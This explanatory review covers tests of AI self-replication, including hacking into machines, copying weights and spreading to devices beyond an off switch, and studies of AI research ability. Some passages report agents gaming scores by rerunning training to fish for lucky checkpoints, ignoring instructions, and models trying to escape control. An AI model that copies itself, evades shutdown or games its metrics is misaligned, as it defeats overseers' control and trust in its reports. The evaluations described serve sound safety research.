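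The models in the report were between these extremes. They did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and worst at copying themselves onto machines and keeping access to those machines. AISI judged them unlikely to succeed in real conditions. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate, or that it would try to.

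### Tests of the whole chain

Two groups published end-to-end tests in 2026. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could break into another computer and leave a working copy of a model there. Excluding runs in which the agent refused, three successive Claude Opus models succeeded 6%, 16% and 81% of the time at copying an open model's weights rather than their own. The best open model that copied its own weights succeeded 33% of the time.

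The three Claude models broke in on almost every run, so the large improvement came in installing and running a copy afterwards. The oldest and newest models would have scored about equally on a test of breaking in alone. However, the targets were easy and undefended, and the researchers named them in advance. Air and colleagues did not test whether the models could find suitable machines, which they think would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

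In October, Anthropic researchers tested whether smaller models could spread across cheap household devices, which are often poorly secured. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, found that models with up to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the sequence. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines on a simulated network in four of five trials. With only five trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

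The small models' results are a direct example of the gap between completing individual steps and completing the whole chain. All the models faced the same easy conditions, so difficult defences cannot explain why the small ones failed.

Nolan also describes an experiment on recovering from mistakes. When small models left notes for later copies, success at one set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Sinha and colleagues had found that models could do worse after seeing their own errors. These results are compatible because a note about what went wrong is more useful than a long record full of mistakes. The success rate from a single, isolated attempt may therefore be a poor guide to what a series of agents could do.

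The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) sets out the test's limits. The simulated devices required no login, so Zhou and Freeman treat their result as an upper bound on real-world success. The devices were also too small to run the model that directed the copying, so that model ran on a separate server. Switching off that server would have stopped the spread, whereas the main reason to worry about replication is the lack of a central off switch.

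Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and showed no self-replication. He is right that no small model copied itself from device to device without outside support. But the test gives useful evidence about whether models can combine the steps, which could not be determined from scores on the individual steps.

Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that a small model will complete the same simplified test as GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its historical rate. It would still be slow on cheap hardware. According to The Dispute Index, a 26-billion-parameter model spread across 15 television boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, so it would take about seven hours to write 10,000 tokens. Zhou and Freeman think such systems would need days to double in number.

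### What simulated services leave out

RepliBench used simulated versions of outside services, such as payment processors and cloud providers, where it could. This kept the tests safe, but simulated services don't have to behave like real companies after the task ends. A real provider might accept a payment, then notice something odd days later and close the account. Its staff might respond to another customer's complaint or ask for more documents. A copy would also have to pay its bills every month. AISI notes that a real-world agent would have to complete several actions in sequence without being detected.

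Most of these omissions make the tests easier than reality. Simulation can also make a model seem less capable, because a model that recognises a test may refuse a task it could have done. The missing defences probably matter more, particularly for persistence, because a short test cannot show whether a copy would survive people spending weeks trying to remove it. A group of copies would last only if they set up replacements at least as fast as people shut them down, and none of these tests measured both rates.

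In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies that addressed it had conflicting results. The rating reflects the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of replication. None of the 19 studies gave strong reasons to expect the same results outside the test environment, and Uuk and colleagues think responsible researchers may never have such reasons for the most dangerous abilities. The most realistic test of self-copying would be to release an agent on the internet and see whether anyone could stop it.

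The end-to-end tests from 2026 used newer models than the review covered. They strengthen the case that agents can complete the chain under easy conditions, but they give little evidence of what would happen if someone were defending the machines.

### What kind of limit remained

Models had little trouble finding an approach to most RepliBench tasks, but in 2025 they lacked the ability to build something that kept working and a way past institutions' identity checks. Both are limits on execution, although neither involves manual work. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes and fix them sooner, but it still has no legal identity, and a bank can make its checks stricter.

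Reliability has improved since then. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure. That figure is in human working time, so it does not show how long an agent could keep a server running. Keeping a server running is mostly waiting, with occasional faults that the agent has to notice and repair. An agent that is good at long software projects could still lose its only server because it failed to pay a bill.

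The tests reveal less about whether an agent would decide to replicate, which is part of the idea stage. Researchers set that goal, so a high score shows only what an agent could do if it tried or if someone told it to. In its April 2025 announcement, AISI suggested that the main barrier might be ability rather than motivation, because models in other experiments had tried to escape human control under certain conditions. Its December report found no evidence that models had attempted to replicate spontaneously. The model's own motives matter less if a person wants to release a self-copying agent and the model does not refuse.

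Identity checks protect only services that ask for identification, so they would not stop an agent that spread through devices with no password, as in Anthropic's simulation. KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* reports that Anthropic wants systems strengthened to make such spread harder. The manufacturers and owners of millions of cheap devices would have to do that work, and many of them have little reason to.

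## The experiment that carried out AI and human research ideas

In the self-copying tests, researchers set the goal and measured how well agents pursued it. Two studies at Stanford University instead compared research ideas from an AI model with ideas from people, and in the second study people carried out both kinds. The studies are a rare direct test of AI's ideas, although their main result, called the "ideation–execution gap", sounds like a finding about execution.

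### Rating ideas on paper

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Forty-nine each wrote one research idea within ten days, and 79 reviewed ideas without knowing their source (24 people did both). All the ideas were about prompting, or finding better ways to word instructions to a language model. People can test these ideas without much computing hardware.

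The AI ideas came from the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each of seven topics, the model read summaries of related papers and wrote 4,000 short ideas, of which only about 200 were distinct. It then ranked them in a tournament of paired comparisons, and the top ideas went to the reviewers. A third set was AI ideas that one of the researchers picked by hand. Before the review, a language model rewrote every idea in the same style so that reviewers could not tell its source from the prose.

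Reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel, giving them an average of 5.64 out of 10, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas. The hand-picked AI ideas scored 5.81. AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but the difference was not significant. The overall scores were close, at 4.85 for the model's own picks and 4.68 for the human ideas. An idea's overall score rose with its novelty and excitement but had almost no correlation with its feasibility, so reviewers seem to have rewarded ideas more for sounding new than for being practical.

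The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that the AI ideas had an advantage because they were selected from many samples, while each person contributed only one idea. Thirty-seven of the 49 people thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in about the top 43% of their past ideas. The comparison is a fair picture of how people might use AI, since a model can easily write thousands of ideas, but it doesn't show that AI can beat a researcher's best work.

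The ratings were also noisy. Si and colleagues split the reviewers in half and checked whether the two halves agreed on which ideas were among the best and worst. The halves agreed 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Novelty is especially hard to judge from memory. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to search for earlier versions of the ideas in 50 AI-written research documents. The experts concluded that 24% of the documents paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it. Reviewers who are not looking for copying may give AI ideas too much credit for novelty.

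### Carrying the ideas out

For the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first study. Participants named their preferred topics, and the organisers then assigned each an idea at random, without revealing its source. Twenty-four people received an AI idea and 19 a human one. They had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and spent 103 hours on average. Fifty-eight reviewers, who also did not know the source of the ideas, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

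| Score out of 10 | Human ideas: on paper | Human ideas: carried out | AI ideas: on paper | AI ideas: carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before anyone carried out the ideas, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ones on all four measures. After people had carried them out, the AI ideas scored lower on all four. The human ideas' scores fell by 0.63 points overall and hardly at all on the other measures, while the AI ideas' scores fell by between one and two points on every measure. The difference between the two drops was statistically significant on all four.

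Chance may have exaggerated that difference. Before they were carried out, the AI ideas in the second study had scored unusually high for effectiveness, at 6.00 compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the first study. The human ideas had scored unusually low, at 4.83 compared with 5.10. Since reviewers agreed so little, some of this was probably luck, which would disappear when new reviewers scored the same ideas. If all of it was luck, the AI ideas really lost about 1.4 points for effectiveness and the human ideas 0.3. The difference would then be about 1.1 points instead of 1.8, but still large on this scale.

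### Whether human ideas won in the end

The evidence that the human ideas were better once people had carried them out is less certain. When Si and colleagues counted each of the 181 reviews separately, human ideas scored significantly higher overall and on excitement, effectiveness and soundness, but not on novelty. When they averaged each project's reviews so that each idea counted once, none of the differences was significant.

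The two analyses disagree because reviews of the same project are not independent. If a project fails, all of its four or five reviewers will tend to mark it down, and counting them separately makes one failure look like several. A standard formula gives the number of independent reviews that N reviews are worth, where m is the number of reviews per project and ρ is the correlation between reviews of the same project:

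effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between reviews of the same project were, say, 0.3, the 181 reviews, about 4.2 per project, would provide as much information as about 92 independent ones. If reviewers of the same project always agreed, the reviews would provide only as much as 43, one for each project. The first analysis also used a one-sided test, which can detect only a human lead and reaches significance more easily. Counting each of the 43 ideas once is safer because the question is about ideas.

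AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than human ideas' scores, even when each idea counts once. This difference in drops is probably easier to detect than the final gap because it is larger. It equals the AI ideas' lead before execution plus the human ideas' lead afterwards, which for the overall score is 0.79 + 0.56 = 1.35. Si and colleagues explain that comparing an idea with its own earlier score removes differences in quality between ideas. That can't have helped much, because they also found that scores before execution mostly correlated only weakly with later scores. The study therefore gives good evidence that AI ideas lost more, but only suggestive evidence that they ended up worse.

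### What the gap measures

The scores of AI ideas fell more after execution (the "ideation–execution gap"), most likely because the first reviewers had overrated them, rather than because people carried them out badly. Execution was similar for both kinds of idea. Reviewers scored how faithfully each project followed its original idea, and the averages were 6.48 for human ideas and 6.42 for AI ideas. Code quality was 3.58 out of 5 for both. Participants made about three changes per idea, all to experimental details such as the choice of dataset.

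The novelty scores support this reading. Poor execution can make a method look ineffective, but it doesn't make the method less original. Yet the novelty scores of the AI ideas fell by about a point, while those of the human ideas didn't fall.

The reviewers' comments suggest how the overrating happened. Reviewers who saw only a proposal often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would be a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but admitted that this was hard to predict. Almost all reviewers who saw results considered how well the method had performed, and they noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that the proposal reviewers had rarely mentioned.

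Some AI ideas also called for more work than anyone could do in three months. One proposed having native speakers of several languages rate a model's answers, which a reviewer praised as a possible major contribution. The person who carried it out replaced the native speakers with an AI judge to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human checking. Six AI ideas and no human ones lost a human evaluation in this way. Excluding those six did not change the main result.

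Participants with AI ideas reported knowing their topics slightly better than those with human ideas, but they spent less time on their projects, averaging 94 hours compared with 113. Less effort could have hurt the AI projects, but people may also have stopped sooner because an idea was plainly not working.

None of this shows whether execution was the bottleneck. Testing that would require varying the ideas and the quality of execution separately. The Stanford study held execution roughly constant by having experienced researchers do the work, so its results can be used to compare the ideas but not to estimate how much improving the execution would have helped.

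*The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) compared 912 economics papers that AI systems had produced from start to finish with 41 papers by people, to estimate how much of the quality gap came from ideas and how much from execution. Language models scored both. The human papers led by 2.23 standard deviations on ideas and 0.90 on execution, and Li attributes 71% of the quality gap to ideas. That figure is the idea gap divided by the sum of the two gaps, 2.23 / (2.23 + 0.90), so it depends on how well the models measured each one. A large human lead on ideas was likely from the start, because the models that scored ideas were trained on the prestige of the journals that published earlier work, and all 41 human papers came from two leading journals.

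### Predicting which ideas will work

If paper ratings are unreliable, a better way to predict results would prevent a lot of wasted work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed 25 experts pairs of ideas from published papers and asked which had performed better. Groups of five experts voted on each of 45 pairs and were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. The researchers also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up related papers. It was right 64.4% of the time, but that is 29 correct answers compared with the experts' 22, so the size of the lead is uncertain. The trained model also scored 63.6% on a set of 35 unpublished ideas from the Stanford project. Models without this training did no better than chance.

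Newer models can forecast results better without special training, at least on narrower tasks. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models propose changes to programs for eight prediction tasks, such as estimating taxi fares, and then ran the changes. Five models forecast the results. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted correctly whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes, and its forecasts explained about half of the variation in outcomes. Bansal and colleagues estimate that testing only the change it ranked highest would capture about 70% of the gain from the best change. That could make many experiments unnecessary, but a small change to a working program is easier to judge than a new research method.

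They also tested how much the executor mattered by having two models implement the same 66 ideas. The two results were nearly the same for 58 of them. This suggests the idea mattered more than the executor on these tasks. However, most changes in the main experiment affected the score only modestly, so different versions would often get similar scores anyway.

### Letting AI learn from the results

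Another response to unreliable ratings is to run every idea and give the AI the results. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this, described in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, which was presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. The system turns written ideas into code, runs the experiments and returns the scores. They tried it on two problems: improving a small language model's mathematics through extra training, and training a small model from scratch as quickly as possible.

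Their more successful method was evolutionary search. In each round, the AI proposed 50 or 80 ideas, and the system tested them all. The AI then wrote new ideas, some by combining earlier successful ones and others by trying something different. The share based on successful ideas grew over time. Within ten rounds, the search raised accuracy on the mathematics problem from 48.0% with the standard method to 69.4%. The best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment reached 68.8%. On the speed problem, the search cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7 minutes, but the best human solution took 2.1 minutes.

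In a test with GPT-5 on the speed problem, the search, which learned from earlier results, clearly beat generating the same number of ideas and keeping the best. But only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better solutions as the search went on, while the other two models soon stopped improving. Tuning settings also contributed much to the record on the mathematics problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found early on that a simpler training method worked better, and then tuned it.

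Si and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to produce more ideas like those that scored well. The average score improved, but the best score did not. The best score matters more in research because one breakthrough is worth more than many small gains. The model increasingly produced safe, simple ideas. On the speed problem, two easy changes made up 51 of 128 ideas at the start of training and 119 of 128 near the end.

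The scoring rule probably encouraged this. An idea whose code failed to run scored zero, however promising it was, and ideas that followed longer reasoning failed more often. The model could therefore raise its average score by proposing ideas that were easy to implement, so weak execution can make the ideas worse too.

Execution also limited the system more directly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas for the mathematics problem ran successfully 84% of the time when the model implemented them itself, but only 42% of the time when GPT-5 did. This gap contrasts with the near-identical results in the test by Bansal and colleagues, perhaps because the ideas here required more complicated changes to the code. The system tested only small models, so its best ideas may not work on larger ones.

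### A narrower range of ideas

AI ideas also tend to resemble one another. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* by Chen, Zhao and Cohan (July 2026) compared the ideas behind 11,683 published papers in machine learning and natural science with ideas from nine AI models. For each paper, the researchers identified four to eight earlier studies that had probably inspired it, and asked the models for a new idea based on those studies.

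The models most often proposed connecting separate lines of work. These "bridge" ideas made up between 47% and 64% of each model's ideas, compared with 12.1% of the human ideas. People more often replaced one part of an existing method or separated two things that earlier work had mixed together. Letting a model reason for longer increased the imbalance in both models tested, and in one of them the share of bridge ideas rose from 50% to 71%. Giving models fuller summaries of the earlier papers did not reduce the imbalance.

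The task may have encouraged bridging, because the instructions told models to look for gaps across a set of papers. Chen and colleagues found the same preference with other wordings, but a person starting from a failed experiment would have different material. The human ideas had also survived execution and publication, while the AI ideas were first attempts. A fairer comparison would include ideas that researchers abandoned.

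Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, found a similar pattern in 219,655 AI ideas from 12 fields. By their measure, the AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out than human papers in the same area, and they stayed closer to the papers the models had started from. Most of the models were small, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also produced a narrower range than people did.

A narrow range of ideas matters most when someone generates thousands in the hope that a few will be excellent, because many will be near-copies. It doesn't make any single idea bad. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated 4,000 ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct.

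### Newer models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more than two years old by late 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated the full execution study with a newer model. The closest study, *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), evaluated AI proposals without carrying them out. It gave six models research literature from before 2026 and compared their proposals with papers that people published in 2026. Eleven reviewers scored a sample of 96 AI proposals and 96 human papers from 0 to 100.

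The AI proposals scored 50 for expected success, compared with 71 for the human papers, but were only four points behind on presentation. In the 2024 study, reviewers had thought AI ideas at least as likely to work as human ones. The human side now consisted of finished research instead of ideas that people had often thought of on the spot, so the change doesn't mean that models have become worse. Reviewers guessed that 86% of the AI proposals and 39% of the human papers came from AI, so their opinions of AI may have influenced the scores.

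Zhong and colleagues conclude that models find the right research directions more easily than the right methods. This differs from the biology planning trials, where AI was better at filling in a plan than at choosing one. But the biologists' plans could draw on published procedures, while a new research method has to go beyond them. The evidence for Zhong and colleagues' conclusion is mixed. They published a detailed breakdown for two models, and only one fell further behind people on methods than on problems. The other reached about a third of the human level on both.

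The test left out the strongest models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but proposals from the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Flash still outscored the human papers on soundness, presentation and contribution. Reviewers gave the proposals a lower score for expected success, 62 compared with 71 for the human papers. Nobody can tell without running the proposals whether that lower score was right, or whether reviewers who once overrated AI ideas had begun to underrate them.

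## AI agents doing AI research

In the Stanford studies, an AI model generated the ideas and people carried them out. AI companies want a single agent to choose an approach to a research question, write the code, run the experiments and report the findings. If that worked, AI could speed up its own development. Tests from 2026 suggest that agents can now do most of the engineering but are much worse at deciding what their results mean and what to try next.

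### Two unpublished papers

Most tests of AI research give the agent a score to raise, such as the speed of a program, but open-ended research has no such score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a shadow evaluation, in which an agent works on the question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the result. The answer is not online or in the agent's training data, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

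The question for one of the two papers was whether a language model's personality could be divided into separate traits that people could adjust by changing the model's weights. The task for the other was to create an alarm that would go off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data became less accurate because the new data differed from the old. The authors wrote the questions for the agents without hinting at promising approaches.

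Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days using OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents. It had $3,000 for its own running costs, plus time on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models. It could delegate work to other agents, have one of them review the paper as a conference referee would, and send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the personality paper a 2 and the alarm paper a 1. They complained of poorly justified data and experiments, impenetrable writing and a lack of new contributions.

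But the agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU servers, ran hundreds of experiments and collected reviews through the web and email. People fixed one bug in OpenClaw, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The authors also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents then tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, rejected them on weak evidence and moved on to something less ambitious. The agent studying personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no such alarm was possible. One of the graders, Viet Nguyen, called that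 conclusion "a huge leap".

### Five ways the agents failed

Kirgis and colleagues identified five causes of failure from the agents' logs. Some are failures of judgment, which fall between the idea stage and execution. Judgment here means deciding from the results so far how good the work is and what to do next.

| Failure | Example | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudging the standard for publication | Relying on hand-picked or artificial data | Judgment |
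| Not solving flaws in the design | Adding caveats instead of designing a stronger test | Idea |
| Not backtracking | Never starting again, though reviews kept rejecting the paper | Judgment |
| Using resources badly | Finishing with more than half the $3,000 unspent | Execution |
| Not following instructions | Exceeding page limits and ignoring rules about exploration time | Execution |

The categories overlap. For example, one agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected the paper again. This was both a poor use of time and poor judgment about whether the paper was finished.

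The agents' ideas failed late in the projects, so a study that graded only their opening proposals would have missed the problem. When an experiment fails, researchers need new ideas that take account of what went wrong. David Africa, who graded the personality paper, noticed that each time the agent dropped a hypothesis, the replacement was narrower and duller.

The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision, and it found many of the faults that the human graders later found. But it listed the fatal faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. They answered serious objections by narrowing their claims, which made the papers more accurate but no more interesting.

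If AI reviewers can reliably recognise bad research, developers could use their verdicts to train better research agents. These two projects cannot show whether AI reviewers are that reliable, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

The collaborators disagreed about why the agents did not recover. Some blamed a lack of creativity, while others thought the agents had become locked into their early conclusions. If the second explanation is right, an agent might recover by handing the question to a new agent that knows nothing of the failed attempts. The agents could have done this but rarely did.

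When Kirgis and colleagues gave the alarm question to GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, its experiments were again too weak and its paper again contributed nothing new. But this agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It also found a real dataset, whereas Opus 4.8 had mostly used artificial changes. The agents' misuse of resources therefore varied with the model and software, while the more basic research failures stayed the same.

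### How much two cases can show

Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents fail. If agents could write an acceptable paper half the time, two papers would still both be rejected one time in four. Leading conferences also reject most papers by people, so the graders' reasons are more informative than the rejections.

The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own solutions. The rules may also have encouraged negative results, because the agents had to submit a paper and could not simply report failure. Kirgis and colleagues add that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. They published the logs and reviews so others could check their interpretation.

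More time would probably not have helped, since the agents left so much of their budget unused. A better model might have helped, but the researchers could not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

Models newer than Opus 4.8 have had similar trouble with a different kind of work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

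### When execution was the obstacle

A year earlier, agents had rarely got far enough for their research judgment to matter. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 461 tasks based on 51 published AI papers. Given a research question and incomplete code, the agents had to design an experiment, write the missing code, run it and draw a conclusion. They sometimes scored 20 to 35% on individual parts, such as the design or the code, but completed a whole working experiment only 0.5% of the time.

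The chain model explains how both figures can be true. If four independent steps each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is only 0.8%.

Problems with execution stopped nearly every attempt in *EXP-Bench* in 2025, but neither of the two projects in the 2026 shadow evaluations. Because the tasks differ, these results can't be used to calculate a rate of improvement.

### Inventing a training method

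Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a post-training method as good as one humans had recently invented (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Post-training is the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a new method. Epoch compared their methods with SDPO, a published technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

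On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the existing method, but it also made training slower. After adjusting for this and counting only improvements within the rules, Epoch put the figure at 15%. Sol seems to have got even that by copying earlier methods. In Owen's full report, Fable 5 reached 2%, effectively no improvement.

SDPO is a demanding comparison because it is a published success, and most ideas researchers try do not work. Anthropic's restrictions may also have held Fable 5 back. The result is good evidence that these models could not produce a strong new method on request, but it does not show how they compare with a typical researcher given the same time and chips.

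Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that one would score well by luck, and Fable 5 described some of its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). The agents in the shadow evaluations instead dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, possibly because they had to satisfy reviewers who would read the whole paper, whereas Epoch's agents were trying to raise a score.

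Epoch then tested agents that already had the idea. It gave Fable 5 the SDPO paper and also tested GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, newer models that appeared to have memorised the method. None of them matched the original result. Owen and Bye conclude that generating ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks.

This is close to the experiment that the Stanford studies lacked, because it gives the agent a good idea and leaves the rest of the work to it. If ideas had been the only bottleneck, the agents should have matched SDPO once they had the idea. However, the remaining work involved more than writing code. Fable 5.1 started to build the right method, then abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. The agents in the shadow evaluations had also given up on good ideas too early, so poor judgment probably caused at least part of this failure.

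### Improving training with familiar ideas

Agents have done much better when a task has a clear score and known ideas are enough. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) describes 153 runs by 18 models on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The agents started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. They had no internet access, but they knew a better method existed.

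| Model | Fewest steps | Share of the gap to the human record closed | Running time of the best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 days |

No run produced a fundamentally new method. Almost every model found the same successful ingredients, all similar to published methods. The models differed in how they experimented. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad result, or mistook a bug in their own code for evidence against it. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique this way. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and retried failed ideas after changing other parts of the method. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together.

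These runs make it unusually easy to separate the effect of ideas from that of the later stages, because most models had similar ideas. Differences in ideas therefore cannot explain most of the gap between 8% and 82%. Execution and judgment mattered more, at least on a problem where an agent could make most of the progress with familiar ideas.

The exact ranking is less reliable. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours, so the ten-step gap between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 could easily be due to chance. Fable 5 also ran three times as long as Opus 5, and their best runs were only 35 steps apart after 24 hours.

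The percentage also depends on the starting point. Prime Intellect mentions another test on the same kind of problem in which agents recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. In earlier work by Si and colleagues, an automated search nearly halved the training time of a small model but remained far behind the best human solution. An agent can close most of the gap when the starting method lacks several well-known improvements, but much less when people have already made the easy ones.

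### What company figures say about ideas

AI companies can observe far more AI research than any outside test covers, but they choose what to publish. METR (2026) warns that reports of AI's contributions are biased towards successes and that these contributions are hard to compare with human effort.

According to an October 2026 report by Infobae on Anthropic's securities filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. This is strong evidence that AI does much of the execution, but almost no evidence about whether it supplies the ideas, because the figure would be the same whether Claude or a person had decided what the code should do.

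A large increase in code also produces a smaller increase in research. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were producing eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers once spent half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model gives

research output = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times the earlier level

The true figure could be lower if AI writes longer programs for the same purpose, or if people ask for code of little value. Kwa considers roughly 2.5 a reasonable central estimate. METR's May 2026 survey asked about gains in speed and value separately, because finishing a task sooner has little benefit if the task did not matter.

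According to Anthropic's filing, daily code per engineer had risen to more than 45 times the 2024 level by the third quarter of 2026. The same formula gives 6.7 times as much research for this increase, but the estimate is much less certain. For an eightfold increase, the result is between about 2.7 and 2.9 whether extra code is a poor or a fairly good substitute for other research work. The same assumptions give anything from 3.7 to 12 for a 45-fold increase. Such a sudden jump also makes it more important to know how much of the new code was useful.

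Anthropic's estimate of who leads its research comes closer to measuring ideas. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Leading a project presumably includes many decisions about what to do next, but the percentage does not show whether those decisions were good. The agents in the shadow evaluations led their projects almost entirely, and the graders rejected both papers.

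In June, Anthropic also claimed, according to The Decoder, that people make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. This may be consistent with the 26% figure for leading the work, because a count of decisions gives small and large ones equal weight. A person might make one decision in 20 and still choose the question, the method and when to stop. In April, Anthropic had described the speed-up from AI as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment".

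OpenAI's evidence is similar. GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague request. The execution is impressive, and the request left Sol many choices, but this does not show that Sol invented a new way to train models. OpenAI judged in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that neither model reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

Google DeepMind's statements differ on how much AI has sped up its own AI research. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that the company had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In an interview covered by The News International in November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI self-improvement a major factor in recent gains. Both could be true, because if each improvement is harder to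 find than the last, a company may need much more help from AI just to keep progressing at the same rate. Neither statement includes a figure for how many of the ideas came from AI.

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) compared people using Claude Fable 5 with people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 as they tried to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The researchers assigned the models at random and gave everyone the same task, so people could not inflate the result by choosing work that suited AI. But because the researchers also set the goal, the study does not measure whether AI helps people choose a research question. Both groups used AI, so the study also does not show how people would have done without AI.

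### Faster progress and its causes

A company's results could show whether AI is speeding up research even if nobody can trace each contribution. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra and Denain calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026).

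This is good evidence that something changed at OpenAI, but it doesn't show what, because better ideas, more chips, better data and fixing old mistakes would all lower the loss. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that two years of ordinary human research produced results all at once, after a period in which OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining, and that the company also had spare computing power. That would explain a sudden improvement without any ideas from AI, although it does not rule them out.

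The measure also leaves out part of AI research. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. An agent could have excellent ideas about that stage without changing the loss.

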